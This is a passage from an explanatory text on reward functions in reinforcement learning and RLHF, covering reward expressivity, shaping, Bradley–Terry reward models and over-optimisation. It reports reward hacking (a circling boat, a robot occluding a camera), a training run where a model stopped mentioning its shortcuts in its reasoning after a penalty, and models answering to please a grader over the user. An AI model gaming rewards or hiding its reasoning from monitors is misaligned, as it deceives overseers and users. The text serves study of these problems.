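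Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and its abilities, including knowledge, learning and perception, can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their hypothesis is about which abilities an agent would develop by pursuing a reward, while Sutton's earlier one is about which goals a reward can express. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) objected in a published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*.

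Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions a person's preferences must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (whole sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
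|---|---|---|
| Completeness | You prefer one of any two options, or find them equally good | "I can't weigh justice against mercy" |
| Transitivity | If you prefer B to A and A to C, you prefer B to C | A majority vote that goes round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third leaves your preference as it was | A limit on average harm |
| Continuity | If A ranks between B and C, some gamble between B and C is exactly as good as A | Refusing any risk of C, however small |
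| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of your preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | "Do something different from last time" |

The first four conditions come from the utility theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in economics in the 1940s. They guarantee that a utility u exists for whole histories. The reward for each step can then be the change in u that the step brings, and these rewards add up to the total utility. A reward defined this way may depend on everything that happened before the step, and the fifth condition removes that dependence.

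For a language model the fifth condition matters little, because the state contains all the text so far, so the reward can depend on the whole history. The other four still apply. Independence can fail, for example, if the designer wants the highest average score but also wants average harm to stay at or below 1. Responses A, B and C score 1, 2 and 0 as before. B also has a harm of 2, because restarting the printer deletes queued documents, while A and C are harmless. Always writing B would exceed the limit, so the designer prefers A.

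The designer's preference reverses when A and B are each mixed half and half with C. The mixture of B and C has an average harm of 1, which is within the limit, and an average score of 1. The mixture of A and C has an average score of only 0.5, so the designer prefers the mixture with B. No single set of numbers for A, B and C can reproduce both preferences, because A would have to be worth more than B for the first and less than B for the second. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the hypothesis can fail for constrained goals.

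Psychologists such as Kahneman and Tversky found that human choices often violate the conditions for a utility function. Bowling and colleagues respond that people may have consistent goals even if they choose inconsistently, because a goal is distinct from the behaviour of somebody pursuing it. That response is less reassuring for RLHF, where the reward model learns the goal from people's choices.

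### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel and colleagues looked for tasks that no reward function can express. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, or as a ranking of policies or histories. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set earns the highest return and all others earn less.

In one of their counterexamples, an agent alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and in each room it can press a red or a blue button. The task is to press a different colour in each room, so the acceptable policies are red-blue and blue-red. Suppose some reward gives both the highest possible return, M. Each policy's return is the sum of what its two buttons contribute, so the four contributions, red and blue in each room, add up to 2M. The policies red-red and blue-blue use the same four contributions, so their returns also add up to 2M. Neither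 can exceed M, so both equal M. Every reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

The same problem arises with "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the state is just the agent's position. In both cases the state doesn't record what the agent did before. If it included the last button pressed, a reward for switching colours would be enough. In text generation, the state is the text so far, which already includes the model's earlier choices, so these examples are not a direct problem for RLHF.

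Goals about the spread of a language model's responses are hard to express as a reward, because the reward scores one response at a time. Suppose a user asks the model to flip a coin, and the designer wants "heads" half the time. If "heads" scores more than "tails", the best policy always writes "heads". If they score the same, every mix of the two is equally good, including always writing "heads". No choice of scores makes an even split the only best policy. The same problem arises when a designer wants variety in jokes or stories.

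Abel and colleagues also measured how common inexpressible tasks are. They generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these tasks could not be expressed by any reward, and the share of inexpressible tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random tasks may poorly represent the ones people care about. They also developed an efficient algorithm that, given a small environment and a task, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

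One response is to use several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some reward with several components can characterise it. But an agent that receives separate numbers for helpfulness and honesty still has to choose when one rises and the other falls. Yang and colleagues report that developers of language models usually add up the components with fixed weights, which produces a single number again. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis, and so relies on a single number, can encode only goals that are fully comparable with one another.

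### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

A reward can specify the right task and still be hard to learn from. A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step, like a reward of 1 for winning a game of Go. A *dense* reward gives the agent feedback at many or most steps. RLHF normally uses a sparse reward, since the only score comes at the end of the response.

Sparse rewards are easier to specify and leave the agent free to find its own methods. Yang and colleagues credit this freedom for "Move 37", an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. But the agent may succeed for the wrong reasons, or never succeed and so learn nothing. Dense rewards help with both problems, as Clay and colleagues showed in their partial-credit experiments, but somebody has to decide what each step is worth. A reward for good reasoning steps may teach a model to insert phrases that make its text look rigorous.

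*Reward shaping* means adding bonuses to a reward to make learning faster. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the bonuses instead of doing the task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of bonus is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state looks. The potential is zero once the episode has ended. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

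F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs through states s₀, s₁, … s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})]

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. Only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and since Φ(s_T) is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, which doesn't change which policy is best.

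The previous section ended with an example of potential-based shaping. Adding 0.3 to the reward for "Try" and subtracting 0.3 from the reward for whatever follows it corresponds to a potential of 0.3 for the state after "Try" and zero for every other state.

A bonus for every token can change the best policy. Suppose a designer wants fuller answers and adds 0.1 per token. Response B, with two tokens, now earns 2.2. A version of "Give up" padded with 38 useless tokens still gets 0 from the reward model, but its bonus is 4, so it beats B. The designer could avoid this by using a potential of 0.1 times the number of tokens so far. The padded response would then gain 4 along the way and lose 4 when it ended.

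That safe version would also have no effect on length once training had found the best policy, which may not be what the designer wants. Many of the bonuses Yang and colleagues list under reward shaping for language models, such as those for length, format and style, deliberately change the task. For example, one method gives zero reward to any response above a maximum length, and lowers that maximum during training.

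### From comparisons to scores

Learning a reward from human comparisons requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Give each response i a positive strength wᵢ, and assume that people choose i over j with probability wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ). A response with three times the strength of its rival then wins three times out of four. To allow scores of any size, including negative ones, write each strength as wᵢ = exp(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

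P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))] = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. This is the softmax from the first section, applied to two scores.

In the printer example, B scores 2, A scores 1 and C scores 0. B therefore beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and C with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and A beats C with probability 0.731. Chess Elo ratings work the same way, in that a gap in rating points corresponds to a probability of winning.

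The model assumes that, among three responses, the odds for two of the comparisons determine the odds for the third. The odds of B beating A are 2.72 to 1, and so are the odds of A beating C, so the odds of B beating C must be their product, 7.39 to 1. This is a strong assumption, because people's preferences may not follow this rule. If labellers preferred B to A, A to C and C to B, each two-thirds of the time, the best-fitting scores would all be equal, and the model would give each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

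Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. For one comparison, with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, the result is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

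With the scores above, a labeller who chooses B over A adds a loss of 0.313, and one who chooses A adds 1.313.

Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, with a force equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If B's score is 1 higher than A's, a vote for B pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.269, and a vote for A pushes them together with a force of 0.731. If 731 of 1,000 labellers choose B, the total forces are 731 × 0.269 and 269 × 0.731. These are equal, so training settles at a gap of 1. With 900 votes for B, it would settle at a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

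If all 1,000 labellers chose B, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the scores grew. When each pair has only one label, as is common, every pair looks unanimous. A large network can then overfit, lowering the loss by memorising the pairs. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons for this reason. InstructGPT's reward model also overfit when Ouyang and colleagues mixed the pairs from each ranking into the dataset as if they were unrelated, because those pairs overlap heavily. They instead kept all the pairs for a prompt together and averaged their losses.

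The loss uses only which response the labeller preferred, although labellers often also record how strongly they prefer it. Meta used this information in training its open model Llama 2, by subtracting a margin from the gap between scores. If a labeller rated one response 5 and the other 2, the reward model had to separate their scores by 3 more than it would without the margin to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as it scaled up training.

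### The 2017 experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues were the first to make this approach work with large neural networks. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human ratings and rankings, but on much simpler tasks. Using a person directly as the reward function would have taken too much human time, since the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

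"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes three processes that ran at the same time. An agent acted in a game or simulation and learned from the rewards that the current reward model predicted. A program cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person in pairs. The reward model trained on the person's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. People answered most questions in three to five seconds, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

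The labellers could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The program discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare, which in effect enforces the completeness condition by leaving out the cases that break it. The loss also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeded 95%, however far apart the scores were.

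| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward in all eight |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most, but never passed the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| Running on one leg, by a two-legged robot | 800 | Learned to move forward on one leg |
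| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the episode |

Training the backflip took less than an hour of human time, and there was no obvious way to write a reward function for it. For the games, about 5,000 comparisons cost roughly $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and computing cost $25. But the results with human feedback came from single training runs, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for two of the robotics tasks and all three new behaviours.

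In some tasks, human feedback worked better than the true reward. In Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the game's score gave it little to learn from. By preferring clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, the labellers unintentionally shaped the reward, and the agent learned faster.

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed, using artificial labels computed from the true reward. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning to predict the clips' total rewards, while on the games neither was consistently better. Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had not been trained on the kinds of behaviour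 the agent developed later. This is an early case of over-optimisation, which the next section covers.

The reward model in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gave the agent a dense reward, meaning a reward at every step, and the score of a clip of behavior was the sum of the rewards over its steps. The reward model in InstructGPT gave a single reward for the whole response.

### What comparisons cannot determine

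Suppose we add 5 to every score in the printer example, so that B has 7, A has 6 and C has 5. The differences between scores stay the same, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities and the loss do too. Since the comparisons determine only these differences, we can't tell from a score of 2 alone whether a response is good. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

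In RLHF, the amount added can also differ between prompts, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward model could score responses about printers around 7 and responses about poetry around −3, and no comparison would contradict it. This doesn't change which response is best for each prompt, but it means a higher score on one prompt than on another is not evidence of a better response.

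Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what about the reward would remain undetermined even with unlimited data, depending on what people compare. If people compare whole episodes, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the comparisons leave undetermined only the rewards for steps that can never occur and any potential-based shaping, such as moving 0.3 of the reward from the token after "Try" to "Try" itself.

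If people can compare fragments of any length, from clips like those Christiano and colleagues used down to single steps and empty fragments, the ambiguity about shaping disappears. Comparing two fragments that differ in one step isolates that step's reward, and comparing a fragment with an empty one, whose total reward is zero, fixes the zero point. Judgments of whole responses, the usual data for language models, therefore carry less information than judgments of parts would.

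Skalse and colleagues also found that perfectly consistent labellers reveal less than inconsistent ones. If every labeller always prefers B to A and A to C, their choices show only the order of the responses. If 73% prefer B to A, that percentage also shows how much higher B's reward is. This works only if people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which errors are more common when the rewards are closer, and Skalse and colleagues expect real labellers to depart from it.

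The size of the gaps between scores matters when the model has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. If a model can either write A, for a certain score of 1, or search the web and then write B or C with equal probability, its best choice depends on how much better B is than A and how much worse C is. With scores of 2 for B and 0 for C, searching has an expected score of 1, the same as writing A. Searching would be better if B scored 3 and worse if B scored 1.5, even though the order of the responses is the same in all three cases. Gaps also matter for a single response without tools, because RLHF weighs any gain in reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

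Even unlimited comparison data would not determine the reward for situations that could not occur when people made the comparisons. If the model later works in an environment with quite different possible states, its reward there depends on how the reward model happens to generalise. The problem is worse for rewards learned from demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that if such a reward depends on the next state, a change in the probabilities of what follows an action can be enough to leave it almost unconstrained.

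Pooling comparisons from many people also hides why they disagree. If 73% of votes favour B over A, every labeller may find the choice close and lean slightly towards B, or 73% of labellers may strongly want B while the other 27% strongly want A. The Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of about 1 in both cases, and the policy learns to favour B for everyone.

### Whole responses, steps, checks and judges

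A reward model trained on comparisons is one of several sources of reward for a language model. To see how the others differ, suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6, and the model writes three steps: 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 48, then 60 + 48 = 102. The second and third steps are wrong, but their errors cancel, so the final answer is right.

| Source of reward | What it produces | Result for this response |
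|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | One score for the whole response | Depends on how labellers judged similar responses |
| Outcome reward model | At every token, the probability that the final answer will be right | In training, a label of "correct" on every token |
| Process reward model | A score for each step | Correct, incorrect, incorrect |
| Verifiable reward | The result of a check by a program | 1, if the program checks only the answer |
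| Language-model judge | A score or a choice, following written instructions | Depends on the instructions and on whether the judge spots the errors |

An outcome reward model learns from responses marked right or wrong, so it doesn't need pairs of responses to compare. Its output at each token resembles a critic's, but a critic estimates the expected remaining return under the current policy, so it must be updated as the policy changes.

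A process reward model would catch the errors here, but it needs a label for every step. According to Yang and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps by hand, producing the PRM800K dataset. Others have tried to avoid hand labeling by having a model finish the solution many times from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This method may label a bad step as good, because a model can recover from a wrong step or, as in this example, make a second mistake that cancels the first. Zhang and colleagues found that these automatic labels were often worse than human ones, and proposed keeping only the steps on which two kinds of automatic judgment agree.

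Verifiable rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but they don't apply to open-ended requests, such as requests for a poem or advice about a printer.

A language-model judge can score responses to such requests without any new human labels. The judge receives the prompt, one or two responses, and instructions on what to look for. But judges tend to favour longer responses, and their choice between two can depend on which comes first. Yang and colleagues add that judges are unreliable on complicated factual questions. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that judges still tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests designed for reward models.

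A simple way to test a reward model is to count how often it gives the higher score to the response a person preferred. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and the choices of other labellers about 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, which was about 73%.

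The printer example shows why a reward model shouldn't be expected to agree with 100% of people's choices. Suppose the model has learned the scores of A, B and C perfectly, and people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Because the reward model always picks the higher-scoring response, it agrees with 73.1% of the choices between A and B, 73.1% of those between A and C, and 88.1% of those between B and C. With equal numbers of each pair, the overall agreement is 78%. The other 22% comes from disagreement among people, which no reward model could predict.

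An agreement rate therefore means little unless we know how close in quality the two responses in each pair were. Many of the newer benchmarks that Lambert lists avoid this problem by using questions with a known right answer, or by checking whether a reward model's scores match the results of other tests. The first kind measures correctness more than taste, but RLHF needs a reward model to judge taste. A reward model that agrees with people on a fixed set of responses may also misjudge the unusual ones that a policy starts to write once training pushes it towards higher scores.

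## When a higher reward no longer means a better response

A reward model's mistakes matter more as training goes on, because the policy moves towards the responses that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. Suppose the printer user tries each piece of advice and then scores it. "Try again" (A) gets 1.5, because a second attempt often works. "Try restarting" (B) gets 1, because restarting deletes the queued documents. "Give up" (C) gets 0. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0, because the labellers only read the text and never saw the lost documents.

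The table follows the policy as training makes B more and more likely.

| Stage | A | B | C | KL from the start | Reward model's average score | User's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Early | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.54 | 1.13 |
| Later | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.80 | 1.08 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first both scores rise, because training removes C, the worst response by either measure. Once C is almost gone, training can raise the reward only by replacing A with B, which the user likes less. The user's score peaks early and ends below where it started, while the reward model's score rises throughout.

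*Over-optimisation* means training so hard on an imperfect reward that true quality falls, as it does here after the early stage. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. People tend to use "reward hacking" for a particular trick and "over-optimisation" for the rise and fall of the true-quality curve.

A badly trained policy is a different problem. If the policy's entropy collapses early and it writes A every time, its average score from the reward model stays at 1 when it could have reached 2. Better training would raise that score, but when the reward is hackable, better training can make the responses worse. Honest disagreement among raters, like the earlier 73–27 split between B and A, is also a separate problem, because the reward model may have learned that split correctly.

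New human judgments of the policy's current responses help distinguish these cases. If people prefer the older model's responses while the reward model scores the new ones higher, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the reward model. If people disagree with each other much as the original labellers did, more of the same labels won't resolve the disagreement, and somebody has to decide how to weigh the two groups' preferences.

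### The boat that went in circles

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play it, using the game's score as the reward. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) how the boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

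An invented example shows how circling can score more than finishing the race. If a full race passes 30 targets worth 10 points each, finishing earns 300 points and ends the episode. If three targets keep reappearing in one spot, each circle earns 30 points, so the eleventh circle takes the total past 300. The learning algorithm did its job by finding a way to score more points, but the designers had assumed that points would track progress round the course, as they do for a person who is trying to win.

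Human feedback doesn't remove the problem. In another case that Skalse and colleagues cite, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, and the reward model mistakenly gave it a high reward.

An agent could also interfere with the machinery that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Researchers call this *reward tampering*. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and consider the line between it and other hacks somewhat blurred. A reward function could in principle penalise tampering too, if the state records the effects of the tampering.

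### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function, here the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the other, the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition doesn't require either policy to be the best available, because training often ends before reaching the best one and can jump unexpectedly from one behaviour to another.

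Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of reward functions is hackable because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms produce such a reversal.

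A proxy that ignores differences in importance can be safe or unsafe, depending on how large those differences are. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for every room cleaned, while the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. This pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because the proxy gives a higher return for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5).

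These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. With the proxy that ignores only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy return, 0, but a higher true return, 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every stochastic policy is possible, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

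Language models are stochastic policies, so by this definition nearly every reward model is hackable. But the definition also covers harmless errors. Suppose the user's true scores for A, B and C were 1, 1.9 and 0, almost the same as the reward model's 1, 2 and 0. Switching from always writing A to writing B 51% of the time and C 49% would raise the reward model's average score from 1 to 1.02 and lower the user's average from 1 to 0.97. No sensible training method would end with that mix, since always writing B is better by both measures.

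Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of hackability relative to a base policy, the policy from which training starts. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, which makes it reasonable to optimise. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

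The reward model in the opening table also meets the newer definition. Under the starting policy, its scores have a correlation of 0.49 with the user's scores, but always writing B lowers the user's average score from 1.05 to 1. If the user's scores were 1, 1.9 and 0 instead, always writing B would raise that average from 1.07 to 1.9, so the reward model would not count as hackable.

### Measuring the rise and fall

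These definitions cover whether true quality can fall, but a developer also needs to know how much training makes it fall. Measuring this with people is expensive, because they would have to judge new responses at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" standard, treating its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

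They optimised using either reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs with no penalty for drift from the starting model, or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but the responses it keeps follow a different distribution from the ones the policy generates. The KL divergence between the two distributions is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

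In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level, with two formulas. They use d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The square root is natural because KL grows with the square of a small change in probabilities. Moving the probabilities of two options from 50–50 to 51–49 gives a KL of 0.0002 nats, and moving them twice as far, to 52–48, gives 0.0008. A score that rises in proportion to the change therefore rises in proportion to √KL.

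The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly extra distance reduces it. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance d at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α / 2β | α² / 4β | α / β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

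For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 for a reinforcement learning run. The gold score peaks at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. By d = 12.2, or about 148 nats, the model is back at its starting score. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the start, where its slope becomes infinite.

Policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before responses got worse. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.79 to 3.09.

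Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

More comparisons helped as well. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

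Making the policy larger had less effect than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

KL is a poor scale for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak on that plot. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either score, such as switching between two equally good ways of opening a response.

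### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model can explain a disappointing gain, but it doesn't easily explain a loss. Suppose a response's proxy score is its true quality plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution, and both average zero. Among responses with proxy score s, average true quality is

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the expected gain in true quality is 80% of the gain in proxy score. This fraction is always positive, so choosing responses with higher proxy scores still improves true quality on average. Gao and colleagues call the gap between the two gains *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

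Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation carries the policy outside the range of responses on which the reward model trained. For example, if longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy may then write answers longer than any the labellers saw, where extra length no longer improves them. In other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, they saw policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

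On this account, collecting new comparisons during training should help, because the reward model is then trained on the kinds of responses the policy has started to write. If k rounds of fresh feedback divide the distance d equally and the constants stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

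The gold model's main limitation is that its labels are correct by definition. Human labels can be wrong about what people want, as in the printer example, where the labellers never learned about the lost documents. A proxy that matched those labels perfectly would still reward the advice to restart. Gao and colleagues' curves leave out this source of error, so they probably understate the problem in real RLHF.

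### What later work has confirmed and revised

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and related methods, which train directly on comparisons. Instead of a gold score, it used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response over a human-chosen answer. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

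Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule for the achievable gain. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, it grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

They derive this from a simplified problem in which responses have independent, normally distributed true scores and the policy has to pick a good one using noisy comparisons. The best of N such scores is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and picking it takes a KL of about ln N, which is why the score rises with √K. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so they can't help the policy beat the best of those 2M. Once K passes roughly ln M, the comparisons can't produce any further gain.

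By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats of KL. Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. Over this 500-fold range, √ln M rises only from 2.53 to 3.55, and the peak scores followed the same curve.

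For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square-root rule fit better, and the difference was statistically significant but still small. The rule also fit reasonably well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

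The results strengthen the case that extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns. The new rule describes the best achievable score, which levels off, and has no term for the fall after the peak, so it doesn't replace Gao and colleagues' formulas. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy, and the judgments again came from a model. They list human preferences and policy training as future work.

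### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a mistake in reward design. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or just by no longer mentioning them.

To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

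If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording of the reasoning could have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of the hacks appeared in the model's reasoning at a roughly constant rate throughout training. That is good evidence that the penalty made these mentions disappear, although both results come from small runs. The reward hacking here also damaged the evidence that developers would use to detect it.

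### Does a trained model pursue reward?

A model can exploit a reward without having any goal that involves reward. Alex Turner made this point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which challenged the common assumption that a well-trained agent will want reward for its own sake.

Turner's argument starts from the fact that the training algorithm uses reward to decide how to change the model's parameters. A language model normally doesn't receive the reward as an input. A high reward strengthens whatever computations led to the response. If the model wrote "Try restarting" because its network links printer problems with restarting, training strengthens that link. The update doesn't add a goal of getting high scores. For the model to pursue reward, computations about reward would first have to influence its responses, so that training could strengthen those computations.

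An agent may not learn the behaviour that its designers meant to reward. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and both behaviours earned the same reward during training.

Unlike that agent, language models have read about reinforcement learning and can reason about how somebody might grade them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions of several leading models saved during training do this without special prompting. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

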